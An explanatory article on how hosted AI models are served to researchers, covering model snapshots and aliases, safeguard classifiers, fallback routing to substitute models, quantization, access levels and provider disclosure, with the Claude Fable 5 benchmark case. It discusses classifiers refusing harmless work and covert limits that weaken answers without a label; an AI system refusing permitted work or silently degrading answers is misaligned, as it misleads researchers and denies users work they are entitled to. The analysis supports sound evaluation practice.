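# How openly AI systems should be served to researchers, and what may stay confidential

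## What does a researcher reach when they query a hosted AI model?

A hosted AI model runs on computers controlled by its developer or a partner cloud company. Users send text over the internet and get text back, but never receive the model itself. They do this in a chat window or through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to the model. Most leading language models reach the public this way. The main alternative is the open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and then run or alter it without the developer's involvement.

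Developers chose hosting partly for commercial reasons and partly to prevent misuse. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, explore a compromise called structured access, in which researchers get the access their studies need through a controlled interface, without a copy of the model. Whatever the terms, the company that made the model decides what researchers can examine, and they depend on that company to tell them exactly what they are examining.

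Several kinds of researcher query hosted models. An academic on the public API pays for each request like any other customer. A member of a researcher programme has applied to the provider and has access that ordinary customers do not. For example, Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos 5.2 model only to organisations it has verified. A contracted evaluator tests a model by agreement with its developer, often before release. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the laboratory with access close to an employee's. A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests models on behalf of a state.

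### One request, from the name to the answer

In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four language models advise simulated carers who had just learned of a relative's dementia. They list the models as GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4.5, Mistral-Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2. A program that runs such a study sends a model name, some instructions, the conversation so far and a few settings. The response depends on the serving configuration, meaning everything on the provider's side that shapes it.

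The model name in a query can be either a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or an alias, which the provider can point to a new snapshot. On Anthropic's API, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates with the next generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists mistaking such names for aliases as a common misconception. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records new versions behind it in June, August and October 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026).

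The response to a query includes the model's name, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that this is only the provider's assertion. They found no public way for an outsider to confirm that the weights, instructions and filters served under that name match the ones the provider evaluated.

The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Researchers who use an API normally write it themselves. In a chat window, the company supplies the system prompt, and outsiders generally cannot inspect the version in use. A result from the chat window may therefore not hold for the API, even when both use the same model family name.

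A safeguard classifier is a separate system that detects restricted requests and blocks or redirects them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, has such classifiers, but Claude Mythos 5 does not, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the researcher's program receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", so a script that counts only errors will miss it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories that may accompany a refusal, including cyber harm, biological harm and help with building competing AI models, and warns that harmless work can trigger these refusals. Some refusals carry no category. The researcher can see that a request was blocked and often the broad reason, while the provider also knows how the classifier works and how suspicious a request must look before it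 acts.

Filters also vary by host. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI models, and OpenAI's own API does not use that filter, so two laboratories can query the same model and have different requests refused.

**Routing and fallback.** Fallback means that another, usually weaker, model answers instead of the one the researcher requested. On Anthropic's API, the researcher turns it on. If a classifier then blocks a request to Fable 5, the API can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8 and return a single response that includes the name of the model that answered and marks the handover. If the block comes partway through a streamed answer, Opus 4.8 continues from the text Fable 5 has already produced. The start of the stream still lists Fable 5 as the model, so a researcher has to read the later records to learn that two models wrote the answer.

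In a long conversation, Anthropic may send later turns straight to the substitute model for about an hour after one fallback. Those turns carry no handover marker because no model declined them, so the researcher has to check the model field and the usage record instead. UK AISI has added fallback support to Inspect, its software for running evaluations. A test that uses this option can produce a score that combines answers from two models, which is harmless if the researcher tracks which model gave each answer. Routing inside the provider's own network is harder to follow. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider in their sample that disclosed it in API responses.

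**Numerical precision.** Quantization rounds a model's weights so that each takes up fewer bits. A model with 120 billion weights fills about 240 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, and about 60 at 4 bits. In the simplest form of quantization, the host picks a step size *s*, stores each weight *w* as the whole number nearest to *w*/*s*, and multiplies by *s* again when the model runs. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. This makes the model cheaper to serve but shifts its calculations a little, sometimes enough to change a word in its output. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The host Together AI tells customers that it serves the model in a 4-bit format, while Groq, another host, does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

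**The sampling settings.** Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the token with the top score. Fonseca and colleagues used this setting for their advisers. It removes one source of chance, but the provider can still change the snapshot behind an alias.

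Some providers no longer let researchers set the temperature or see token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, allows neither. (endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, from November.) Without token probabilities, researchers need many requests to estimate how often a rare token appears, because a token with a probability of 1% turns up only about once in a hundred samples. A provider that returns probabilities gives the figure in one request.

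Many models produce a chain of intermediate reasoning before the answer. On Anthropic's API, researchers can read only a summary of this reasoning, and Anthropic omits even the summary by default on many models. Anthropic explains that the full reasoning travels in encrypted blocks, which the researcher's program sends back with the next turn so that the model keeps its context. Researchers pay for the full reasoning even though they cannot read it. A prompt that asks the model to write its reasoning into the answer may trigger a separate classifier.

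A fixed snapshot does not guarantee that a hosted model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model name, but warns that the request router, classifiers and sampling logic can change and that answers may differ slightly as a result. A bug fix at OpenAI had larger effects. The company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later corrected the way they encoded images, which improved their results on visual tasks under the same model names. OpenAI announced the fix and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Had it said nothing, this would have been a silent update, which Abraham and Bucknall define as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure.

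### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers use three terms from software testing to describe how much of a system someone can access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input). White-box access is full access: the weights, all the activations, the gradients (which show how a change in each weight would alter a result) and the freedom to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper adds "outside-the-box" access for documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

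An academic using a public API has black-box access, and Casper and colleagues stress that researchers with such access cannot study the parts of the system separately. If a model fails to answer a chemistry question, a filter may have stopped the answer, the model may have learned to refuse, or it may not know any chemistry. Where the provider labels refusals, the label settles some of these cases.

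Researchers draw the lines between these terms differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on a researcher's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also define black-box access broadly, to include the raw reasoning, a version of the model without refusal training, and the ability to turn classifiers off. A contracted evaluator with all of that and a student with an ordinary API account could both truthfully report black-box access, though only the evaluator can find out what the model is able to do without refusal training or classifiers. Readers of their results therefore need to know what the access included as well as its label.

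### How much access, and how truthfully described

People arguing about openness often conflate two complaints. The first is that researchers cannot reach enough of the system, which concerns the extent of access. The second is that researchers do not know what they have reached, which concerns transparency about access, that is, whether the provider truthfully tells them.

The literature comes close to separating the extent of a researcher's access from the description of what they have accessed. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it, then combine them in three levels, with minimal information at the black-box level and comprehensive information at the white-box level. But their "information" covers two kinds of thing. A breakdown of the training data gives the researcher more to examine, so withholding it limits the extent of access. The identity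 of the model that answered describes what the researcher already has. Bucknall and Trager also combine the two in one recommendation, where they ask providers to make clear which model a researcher is using and to give details of its size and training data. A company could reasonably withhold the training data and still be obliged to identify the model correctly.

Four invented cases show how the two can come apart.

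Some researchers get extensive access to a model and an honest description of what they are testing. For example, a contracted evaluator receives a model's activations, its raw reasoning and a copy without refusal training. The developer tells her that this version dates from two weeks before release and that the final one will have an extra filter. She finds a dangerous ability and reports it as a finding about that version, so her readers know that the final version, with its filter, still needs to be tested.

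Another evaluator gets the same extensive access to tools. The developer tells him that he is testing the release version of the model, but he is testing an earlier one. His measurements are excellent, but they describe a model that nobody will use.

A provider can give researchers little access and still describe that access honestly. For example, a doctoral student puts 2,000 exam questions, 200 of them on biology, to a model over a public API that doesn't show her the model's probabilities or reasoning. A classifier blocks 140 of the biology questions, and the provider marks each one as blocked. The model gets 80% of the remaining questions right, both in biology and in other subjects. She publishes that figure and states that 140 questions went unanswered.

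In this case, the same student has little access, and the provider misdescribes it. She asks the same questions, but the provider sends those 140 to a weaker model and returns the answers under the name of the model she requested. The weaker model gets 40% of them right. Her overall score is 77%, which looks unremarkable, but her biology score is 52%, and she publishes the finding that a leading model is oddly bad at biology.

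The student has no more access in the third case than in the fourth, but her paper is correct only in the third. The evaluator in the second case had greater access, but it didn't protect him either, because he had no reason to doubt what he was examining. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing by arguing that its results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice. This is true of the system that produced the responses, but it applies to the system named in a researcher's paper only if the two are the same.

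A provider can describe its service honestly and still keep some details confidential. If it tells researchers that it will not reveal the precision at which it runs a model, they will know not to draw conclusions that depend on it. A blanket warning that anything may change at any time is true but less useful, because it does not help the student find the 140 answers that she should set aside. For that, she needs the provider to disclose the limit, either by telling her when it applies or by describing it closely enough for her to recognise. If the limit is covert, the kind at issue in the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, she gets a wrong result and has no reason to look for the error.

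A provider that withholds a model's weights limits how much access researchers have, but it can still state the terms truthfully and completely. A researcher who accepts that she may query a snapshot but not download it knows which claims she cannot support. She can describe how the snapshot behaves but should be careful about explaining the mechanism inside. The provider can also identify exactly which weights it is using without releasing them. The hosting company Replicate, for example, labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if they change and cannot be used to rebuild them. Casper and colleagues go further with what they call de facto white-box access, which lets researchers run any analysis they like on the provider's machines but not copy the model.

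The two dimensions affect each other in one respect. A researcher who has a model's weights can run it and compare the results with the developer's claims, while a researcher without them has fewer ways to check and so depends more on the provider's description being true.

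## Why do researchers need to know how a model is served?

Researchers need providers to describe their services accurately for four reasons. Researchers must know which system produced a result, other people must be able to repeat it, safety findings must apply to the product the public uses, and outsiders must be able to test a company's claims about itself. Each reason calls for somewhat different disclosures, but none requires publishing the model's weights.

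### Attributing a result to a known system

A benchmark score is a claim about one system: this model got this share of the questions right. If a provider sends some requests to a substitute, the score describes a mixture. Let *p* be the share of requests that the substitute answers, *a* the requested model's score on the requests it answers itself, and *b* the substitute's score on the rest. The measured score is

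*S* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*

The doctoral student's provider secretly diverted 140 of her 2,000 exam questions (*p* = 0.07). Accuracy was 80% on the questions the model answered itself (*a*) and 40% on the diverted ones (*b*), which gives 77.2% overall. She cannot recover *p*, *a* or *b* from that score alone, because a model that answered every question itself and got 77.2% right would have produced the same score.

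Independent testers had this problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although they knew about the substitution. Vals AI, a company that runs models through public and private benchmarks, reports in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company had Claude Opus 4.8 answer whenever Fable 5 declined. Among the affected tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts in the field can answer but most other people cannot. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback. When every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

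The two figures appear to come from one set of answers that Vals AI scored twice. The higher one counts right answers from either model, so it equals (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. The lower one counts only Fable 5's right answers but keeps the refused questions in the total, so it equals (1 − *p*)*a*. The difference, *pb*, is 37.6 points and consists entirely of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Questions that Fable 5 answered wrongly count as failures in both scores, so the gap doesn't measure how much science Fable 5 knows.

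The same two figures put limits on *p*. Opus 4.8 cannot have scored more than 100% on the diverted questions, so *p* is at least 37.6%. Fable 5 cannot have scored more than 100% on the questions it kept, so it kept at least 55.6% of them, and *p* is at most 44.4%. Opus 4.8 appears to score 92.42% on the full benchmark, according to Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). If it did equally well on the diverted questions, *p* was about 41%, and Fable 5 answered about 117 of the 198 questions with an accuracy *a* of about 94%. On this estimate, a reader who saw only the 93.18% would credit Fable 5 with about 80 answers that another model wrote, while one who saw only the 55.56% would think it poor at science.

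Averages can hide all of this. On the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. The scores were close because few of the index's tasks triggered the filters.

For the next version of the model, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of tasks that involved a substitute, which is enough to work out *p*, *a* and *b* exactly. On a test called SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks involved one. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks solved) with those tasks included and 10.69% (28 tasks solved) with all of them counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, which is far above both published scores. The tasks with a substitute succeeded 32 times in 195, or 16%. This breakdown still doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have done on the diverted tasks, since they may have been harder.

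Anthropic's own tests show why the formula needs care. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, as Anthropic (2026) states in the system card for the two models, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that Anthropic ran five times each, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials a safeguard stepped in and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Putting the two overall scores into the formula gives

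0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

which is 2.6 points too high. The overall scores are poor stand-ins for *a* and *b*, which have to be the scores on the trials each model actually finished. If Fable 5 got 88% of its own trials right, Opus 4.8 must have managed only about 70% of the trials it took over. Those tasks may be harder than average, or a model may do worse when it inherits another's half-finished work. Chance could also account for part of the difference over 445 trials. Vals AI's counts for Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark point the same way, with 86% of runs solved where Fable 5.1 worked alone and 70% where a substitute helped, though only 23 runs had help.

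To attribute a result, a researcher needs to know the exact model snapshot that produced each answer, and she needs a clear mark on every request that a filter stopped. She doesn't need to know how the filter reached its decision. The mark matters even when no other model answers instead, because a refusal can be mistaken for a failure. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for Inspect, warns that a refusal normally scores zero and then looks the same as a failure. Inspect has an option that raises an error instead. It also helps if the mark is easy to find. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so evaluators who used it had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

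### Three scores under one name

People who see several scores for Fable 5 tend to ask which one is right. At least three are, because they measure different things.

| What the researcher measures | What happens to a restricted request | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the extra safeguards (Mythos 5) | The model answers it | 94.1% (Anthropic) | 88.0% (Anthropic) |
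| The served product, with fallback | Opus 4.8 answers it | 93.18% (Vals AI) | 84.3% (Anthropic) |
| The product without fallback | It counts as a failure | 55.56% (Vals AI) | at most 79.1% |

The last figure is an upper limit because, if 20.9% of trials meet a refusal and every refusal counts as a failure, at most 79.1% can succeed. The GPQA column combines results from two testers, so small differences in it mean little.

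A researcher studying what a thief could do with stolen weights needs the score of the unrestricted model. A hospital choosing a chat assistant needs the score of the served product. The score without fallback suits a programmer who leaves fallback off, and anyone studying how much harmless work the filters stop. In its system card, Anthropic uses either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 depending on the purpose of each test, and labels which one it used.

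Independent testers made different choices too. Artificial Analysis (2026) included the substitute's answers in its overall score of 64.9 and recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks. Anthropic estimated that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. The two rates needn't conflict, because a benchmark full of science questions triggers a biology filter more often than ordinary traffic does. A researcher therefore can't use the provider's average for *p* and has to count the substitutions in her own data.

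Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported the scores separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone and 17.6% of those that Opus 4.8 joined, for a combined 22.0%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also gives a refusal rate of about 35%, which doesn't fit these scores. If Opus 4.8 had joined 35% of the tasks, the combined score would be 21.0%, while a combined score of 22.0% implies that it joined about 15%. Perhaps the 35% counts something other than tasks that changed hands. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy, but readers can see it because Agents' Last Exam published the separate scores.

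A score with Fable 5's filters on directly measures the product on a given date, and a score without them directly measures the model. The Batch concludes that Anthropic's safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, because the public can't reach the model without the filters and Anthropic can retune the filters at any time. That conclusion seems too strong. Hiding the substitution, however, would make both measurements impossible. Every outside tester would then get the served product's score, and most would publish it as the model's own. With a covert limit that weakens answers without a label, such as the one Anthropic first placed on AI research in Fable 5, a researcher can't recover *p*, *a* or *b*.

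### Repeating a result

Science relies on other people being able to repeat a study and get roughly the same result. Results for hosted models can agree quite closely. The maintainer of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%, and Anthropic got 83% using the same test software and effort setting. Vals AI and Anthropic were further apart on Fable 5, at 80.5% and 84.3%, both with fallback to Opus 4.8. Vals AI ran the model at its maximum effort setting and Anthropic at a lower one. Because both published their settings, a third tester knows what to vary first.

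Reproducing a result requires knowing how the model was served, but that doesn't guarantee success, so test procedures need as much documentation as models do. The data company Surge AI tested Fable 5 on GDP.pdf, its benchmark of questions about professional documents. Anthropic could not reproduce Surge's scores and got lower ones, though it presumably knew more about the serving configuration than anyone. The two companies had handled oversized files differently, which may or may not explain the gap.

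Providers also withdraw hosted models. DRACO, a benchmark of research reports from the search company Perplexity, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade answers. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead and warned that its scores are not directly comparable with the originals. Changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of systems stays the same. Google could not restore the old grader by disclosing more about it, so researchers need continued access to the old snapshot, or at least enough warning to finish their work.

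Researchers need only a few things to repeat an experiment on a served model: a model name that always refers to the same snapshot, the settings in use, and a dated notice when the system around the model changes. The model doesn't have to produce identical wording each time, and another laboratory can query the same snapshot without having its weights.

Studies of consumer chat products often lack even a fixed model name. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), Hussain and Vincent tested 110 prompts on ChatGPT's public website, which they chose because so many people use it that way. They identify the system as the versions "publicly served between March and May 2026". ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance guidance in response to 33 of their 55 plainly worded requests. If OpenAI changed the product during those months, the 33 combines results from several systems, and a researcher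 who repeats the test next year and gets 20 won't know whether OpenAI made ChatGPT safer or whether the earlier figure came from a version that lasted a week. This doesn't undermine the paper's main finding, because Hussain and Vincent set out to show what kinds of help a consumer chatbot can produce, and they disclaim any estimate of how often it does. But it does prevent other researchers from using the results as a baseline.

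The comparison of four models as advisers to simulated carers, by Fonseca and colleagues, is a milder case. One of its tables labels Mistral's model mistral-medium-2505, which includes a date, but gives no date for the other three. Anthropic offers a dated name for its model, so the table could have included that one. The main result, that all four models talked too much and offered solutions too early, would probably still hold after a small update to one of them, but the ranking could change more easily. On support for the carers' psychological needs, DeepSeek's model came first with 4.16 and Anthropic's second with 4.14, from seven conversations each. If a reader repeated the study and found the order reversed, they couldn't tell from the labels whether the cause was chance or a new snapshot.

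### Describing what the public uses

The difference between a model and a product matters more in safety research, because safeguards often separate the two. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the cyber requests and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. A paper that reported strong hacking ability in "Anthropic's new model" would be wrong about the public product, even though it described the weights correctly.

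The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a researcher tests Fable 5 for hacking skill, gets unremarkable answers and overlooks the label that names Opus 4.8. She concludes that the new weights are no more dangerous than the old ones, although she never tested the new weights. A similar mistake could easily happen with ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled file. Fable 5's classifiers block that kind of task, so in the formula *p* is 1 and the score is *b*. Anthropic declined to publish a Fable 5 score for that reason. Opus 4.8 scores between 79% and 88% on the test and Mythos 5 between 84% and 93%, depending on the number of attempts, so if a tester published Opus 4.8's result under Fable 5's name, readers would be unlikely to notice the error.

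The public also uses more than one system. Anthropic's apps send a blocked request to an Opus model and notify the user, while the API returns a refusal unless fallback is on. A researcher who tests the API and finds that Fable 5 never helps with some task therefore can't conclude that app users get no help with it, because Opus 4.8 may still help them.

A safety finding can reach the right audience only if the developer states, with dates, which safeguards were on during its own tests and which are on in each version people can use. The developer doesn't have to publish the phrases that trigger a classifier, or how suspicious a request must look before the classifier acts. Those details would help someone get past the classifier, and the finding is complete without them.

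### Checking a company's claims

Companies test their own models and have a commercial interest in high scores, so outside measurement is a useful check. Sometimes it supports the companies' figures. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the scores that laboratories reported on the GPQA Diamond benchmark with scores from its own runs. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%. Mistral reported 48.6% for one of its large models, and Epoch measured 51.3%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch covered only one model per laboratory and one benchmark, so its results offer some reassurance about those scores but little about company claims in general.

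A check like this works only if both sides ran the same system. Anthropic reports 94.1% on GPQA Diamond for Mythos 5. An outsider who tests Fable 5 and counts refusals as failures will get about 56%, and might wrongly accuse Anthropic of inflating its score by 38 points. If she turns fallback on, she will get about 93% and might wrongly announce that she has confirmed the claim, even though another model supplied around 40% of the answers. She needs Mythos 5 itself to test the claim, but Anthropic gives it only to a small group of vetted partners.

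The argument from checking therefore justifies asking more of companies than the other three arguments do. Outsiders can use honest labels to see which claims they can test, but there are some claims they still can't test. For example, Anthropic notes that outsiders can't reproduce some of its results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, because some problems take longer than the public API's one-hour limit. The note saves people a futile attempt, but they still have to take Anthropic's word for the results. Access to the same configuration would help, and a company can grant it on its own machines without releasing the weights.

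Terms of service also affect whether outsiders evaluate a model. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want its private questions stored there. The public lost an independent score, but the foundation could protect its test because it knew the terms beforehand.

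### If the answers are good, does the label matter?

Most people who use Fable 5 want a working spreadsheet or a clear explanation and don't mind which model wrote it. This objection has some support, since the Vals Index moved by about a fifth of a point when refusals counted as failures. Many users would also rather have an answer from Opus 4.8 than no answer.

That is a good argument for fallback, but not for leaving off the label, which users can easily ignore. A user who asks for a spreadsheet can open it and see whether it works, but a researcher reading a published score has only the name printed beside it to go on. Some customers are closer to researchers than to casual users. A company whose work resembles SRE Bench would want to know, before signing a contract for Fable 5.1, that a substitute would be involved in about three-quarters of its tasks.

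### Why not study open-weight models instead?

Another objection is that researchers who want certainty can download an open-weight model, keep the file and control every setting. For many studies this is good advice. Someone developing a new statistical method, or studying how language models represent grammar, rarely needs a particular company's product. DRACO's scores would be easier to compare over time if it had used a grader that nobody could withdraw.

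The advice to use open-weight models fails when the question is about the hosted system itself. Hussain and Vincent wanted to know what the most widely used chatbot would help people do, which they couldn't learn from a downloaded model. Researchers also need the hosted system to test whether Fable 5's filters block legitimate biology work, or whether Anthropic's scores are accurate. If all researchers moved to open-weight models, the systems with the most users would get the least outside study.

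Even when researchers choose an open-weight model, they may not know how it is served. The largest of these models need more computing power than many university groups own, so researchers often rent a copy from a hosting company. They know which weights they asked for but may not know exactly what the host is running, as with Groq's undisclosed precision.

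## How much do providers tell researchers about the models they serve?

Providers publish a lot about their models, but a researcher can rarely connect a published safety test to the exact system that answers her requests. Two studies have measured how much companies disclose. *Silent Updates*, by Abraham and Bucknall, scored them on what they reveal about a model after its release. The other, by a group of university researchers, scores them on transparency in general, from training data to customer numbers.

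### Disclosure after release

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts that serve other developers' models, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI. They scored the nine providers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, the link between safety tests and served models, repeatability and outside monitoring. Most questions were worth one point, but a few, such as how much notice customers get before a model is retired, were worth up to three. The maximum score was 37, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chatbot.

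One person scored all the providers using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, date and quoted passage for each score. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the providers. For questions on which all nine providers got zero, the pair also searched for counterexamples. These shared zeros therefore deserve more trust than the total scores, which depend on one person's judgement and on how each question is weighted. For example, a provider can get three times as many points for a long notice period as for naming the snapshot it tested.

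The average score was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, although Cohere's 22 out of 35 is a slightly higher share of the available points than OpenAI's score. All nine providers offer versioned model names in their APIs. Five document a name that customers can use to stay on one snapshot, and two publish which snapshots their aliases currently point to. Eight keep a changelog, but only two flag changes in it that affect safety, such as a new filter or a shift in what the model refuses.

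The model behind a chatbot is harder to identify. Seven of the companies run a chatbot, and none states which dated snapshot it uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. Hussain and Vincent tested ChatGPT's website over three months, and they probably could not have learned from OpenAI's documentation which snapshot produced their results.

Six of the seven hosts met three of the four host-specific criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Hosts with equal scores still differ in ways that matter to researchers, as Together AI and Groq do on numerical precision. Hosts also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as a sign of fragmentation. The later date could also help a researcher who needed more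 time to repeat an old experiment, as long as Bedrock served the model in the same way.

Despite its title, the study found no case of a provider silently updating a model. Its clearest example of a model changing under a fixed name is DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat`, but DeepSeek recorded the new releases in public notes, so they were not silent by the paper's definition. The scorecard measures how easily a provider could change a model without outsiders knowing, but not how often this happens.

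### From the safety test to the served model

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a chain of custody between nine providers' safety tests and their services, similar to the record police keep to show that an item in court is the one they collected. For each provider, they took the latest safety document and checked whether it named the exact system tested, whether that system was still available through the API, which content policy applied to it, and whether the document gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. They found no complete chain for any of the nine.

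Their example is OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for several variants, including `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. API customers can request a dated snapshot, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced which scores.

If an auditor runs similar safety prompts on the dated snapshot and gets a worse result than the one in the card, the model may have become less safe since OpenAI tested it, or she may have tested a different variant. She also can't look up which usage policy applied to the version in the card, because OpenAI's policies cover the whole service. She can safely report only how the snapshot behaved on the day she tested it.

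The nine providers run safety tests. Seven publish numerical results, and six compare the safety of successive versions, but the results lack a label that ties them to a served model. Anthropic comes closest to providing one. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and the model's API name refers to one fixed snapshot. But some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest that Anthropic found across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest figure is a cautious way to estimate risk, but an outsider can't expect to reproduce it on the public model.

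The finding that no provider offers a complete link covers two problems, naming the model and proving that the API served it. Naming is much easier. OpenAI could do it by printing the name of a dated snapshot beside each score. The auditor would then know which model to request, but she would still have to trust OpenAI that the API served it. Removing the need for trust requires technical proof, such as the content hashes that the host Replicate publishes. Most researchers would benefit more from the names, because a correct name is enough to interpret a result or repeat a study. Proof matters mainly when someone has reason to doubt the provider.

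Not having a separate usage policy for each model seems a less serious failing. If a provider dated each revision of its usage policy, an auditor could work out which revision applied when the provider ran its tests.

### Terms that could deter outside tests

Independent testing could make up for some of these gaps, but Abraham and Bucknall, reading the terms of service broadly, conclude that six of the nine providers restrict it. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking outright, forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall count because a provider could plausibly apply them to benchmarking.

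As evidence that the risk is real, the paper cites Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind. Abraham and Bucknall write that press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct rival, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

Published independent tests also count against the broad reading. Despite the clauses, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis publish scores for Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI has published its own measurements of models from Google and Mistral. The clauses may still discourage a researcher who expects to publish unflattering results and depends on her account, because she has to guess how the provider will interpret its terms. The count of six is best understood as the number of providers that have kept some power to object to a test. Abraham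 and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, which would limit that power.

Cohere shows why disclosure and permission need separate scores. It earned the highest share of the available points and has the most explicit ban.

### When should a provider have to announce a change?

Rules on AI often require a company to act after a "material" or "substantial" change, without defining how large the change must be. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more specific triggers, each with its own duty.

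A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark scores move past a set threshold, its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or it gains a new dangerous ability. The provider would then have to repeat its full safety evaluation. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from its earlier answers, even if it hasn't become more capable. The provider would then update its documentation. A component trigger applies when the provider changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing policy or its tools. The provider would have to log the change within a fixed period, whatever its effect.

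The component trigger may be the most useful for everyday research. If a provider tightened its biology filter halfway through a study, the researcher would know from a dated log entry to compare her results from before and after the change.

The paper lists several weaknesses in its own approach. Its thresholds are only illustrative, and somebody would have to decide which behaviours matter and how much change is too much. Providers could keep a model's behaviour steady on the test prompts while it changed on others. Regulators could rotate the prompts or let qualified outsiders hold a secret set, but neither would remove the problem. The triggers suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, which anyone can modify after download. Companies would probably also resist the extra cost and scrutiny.

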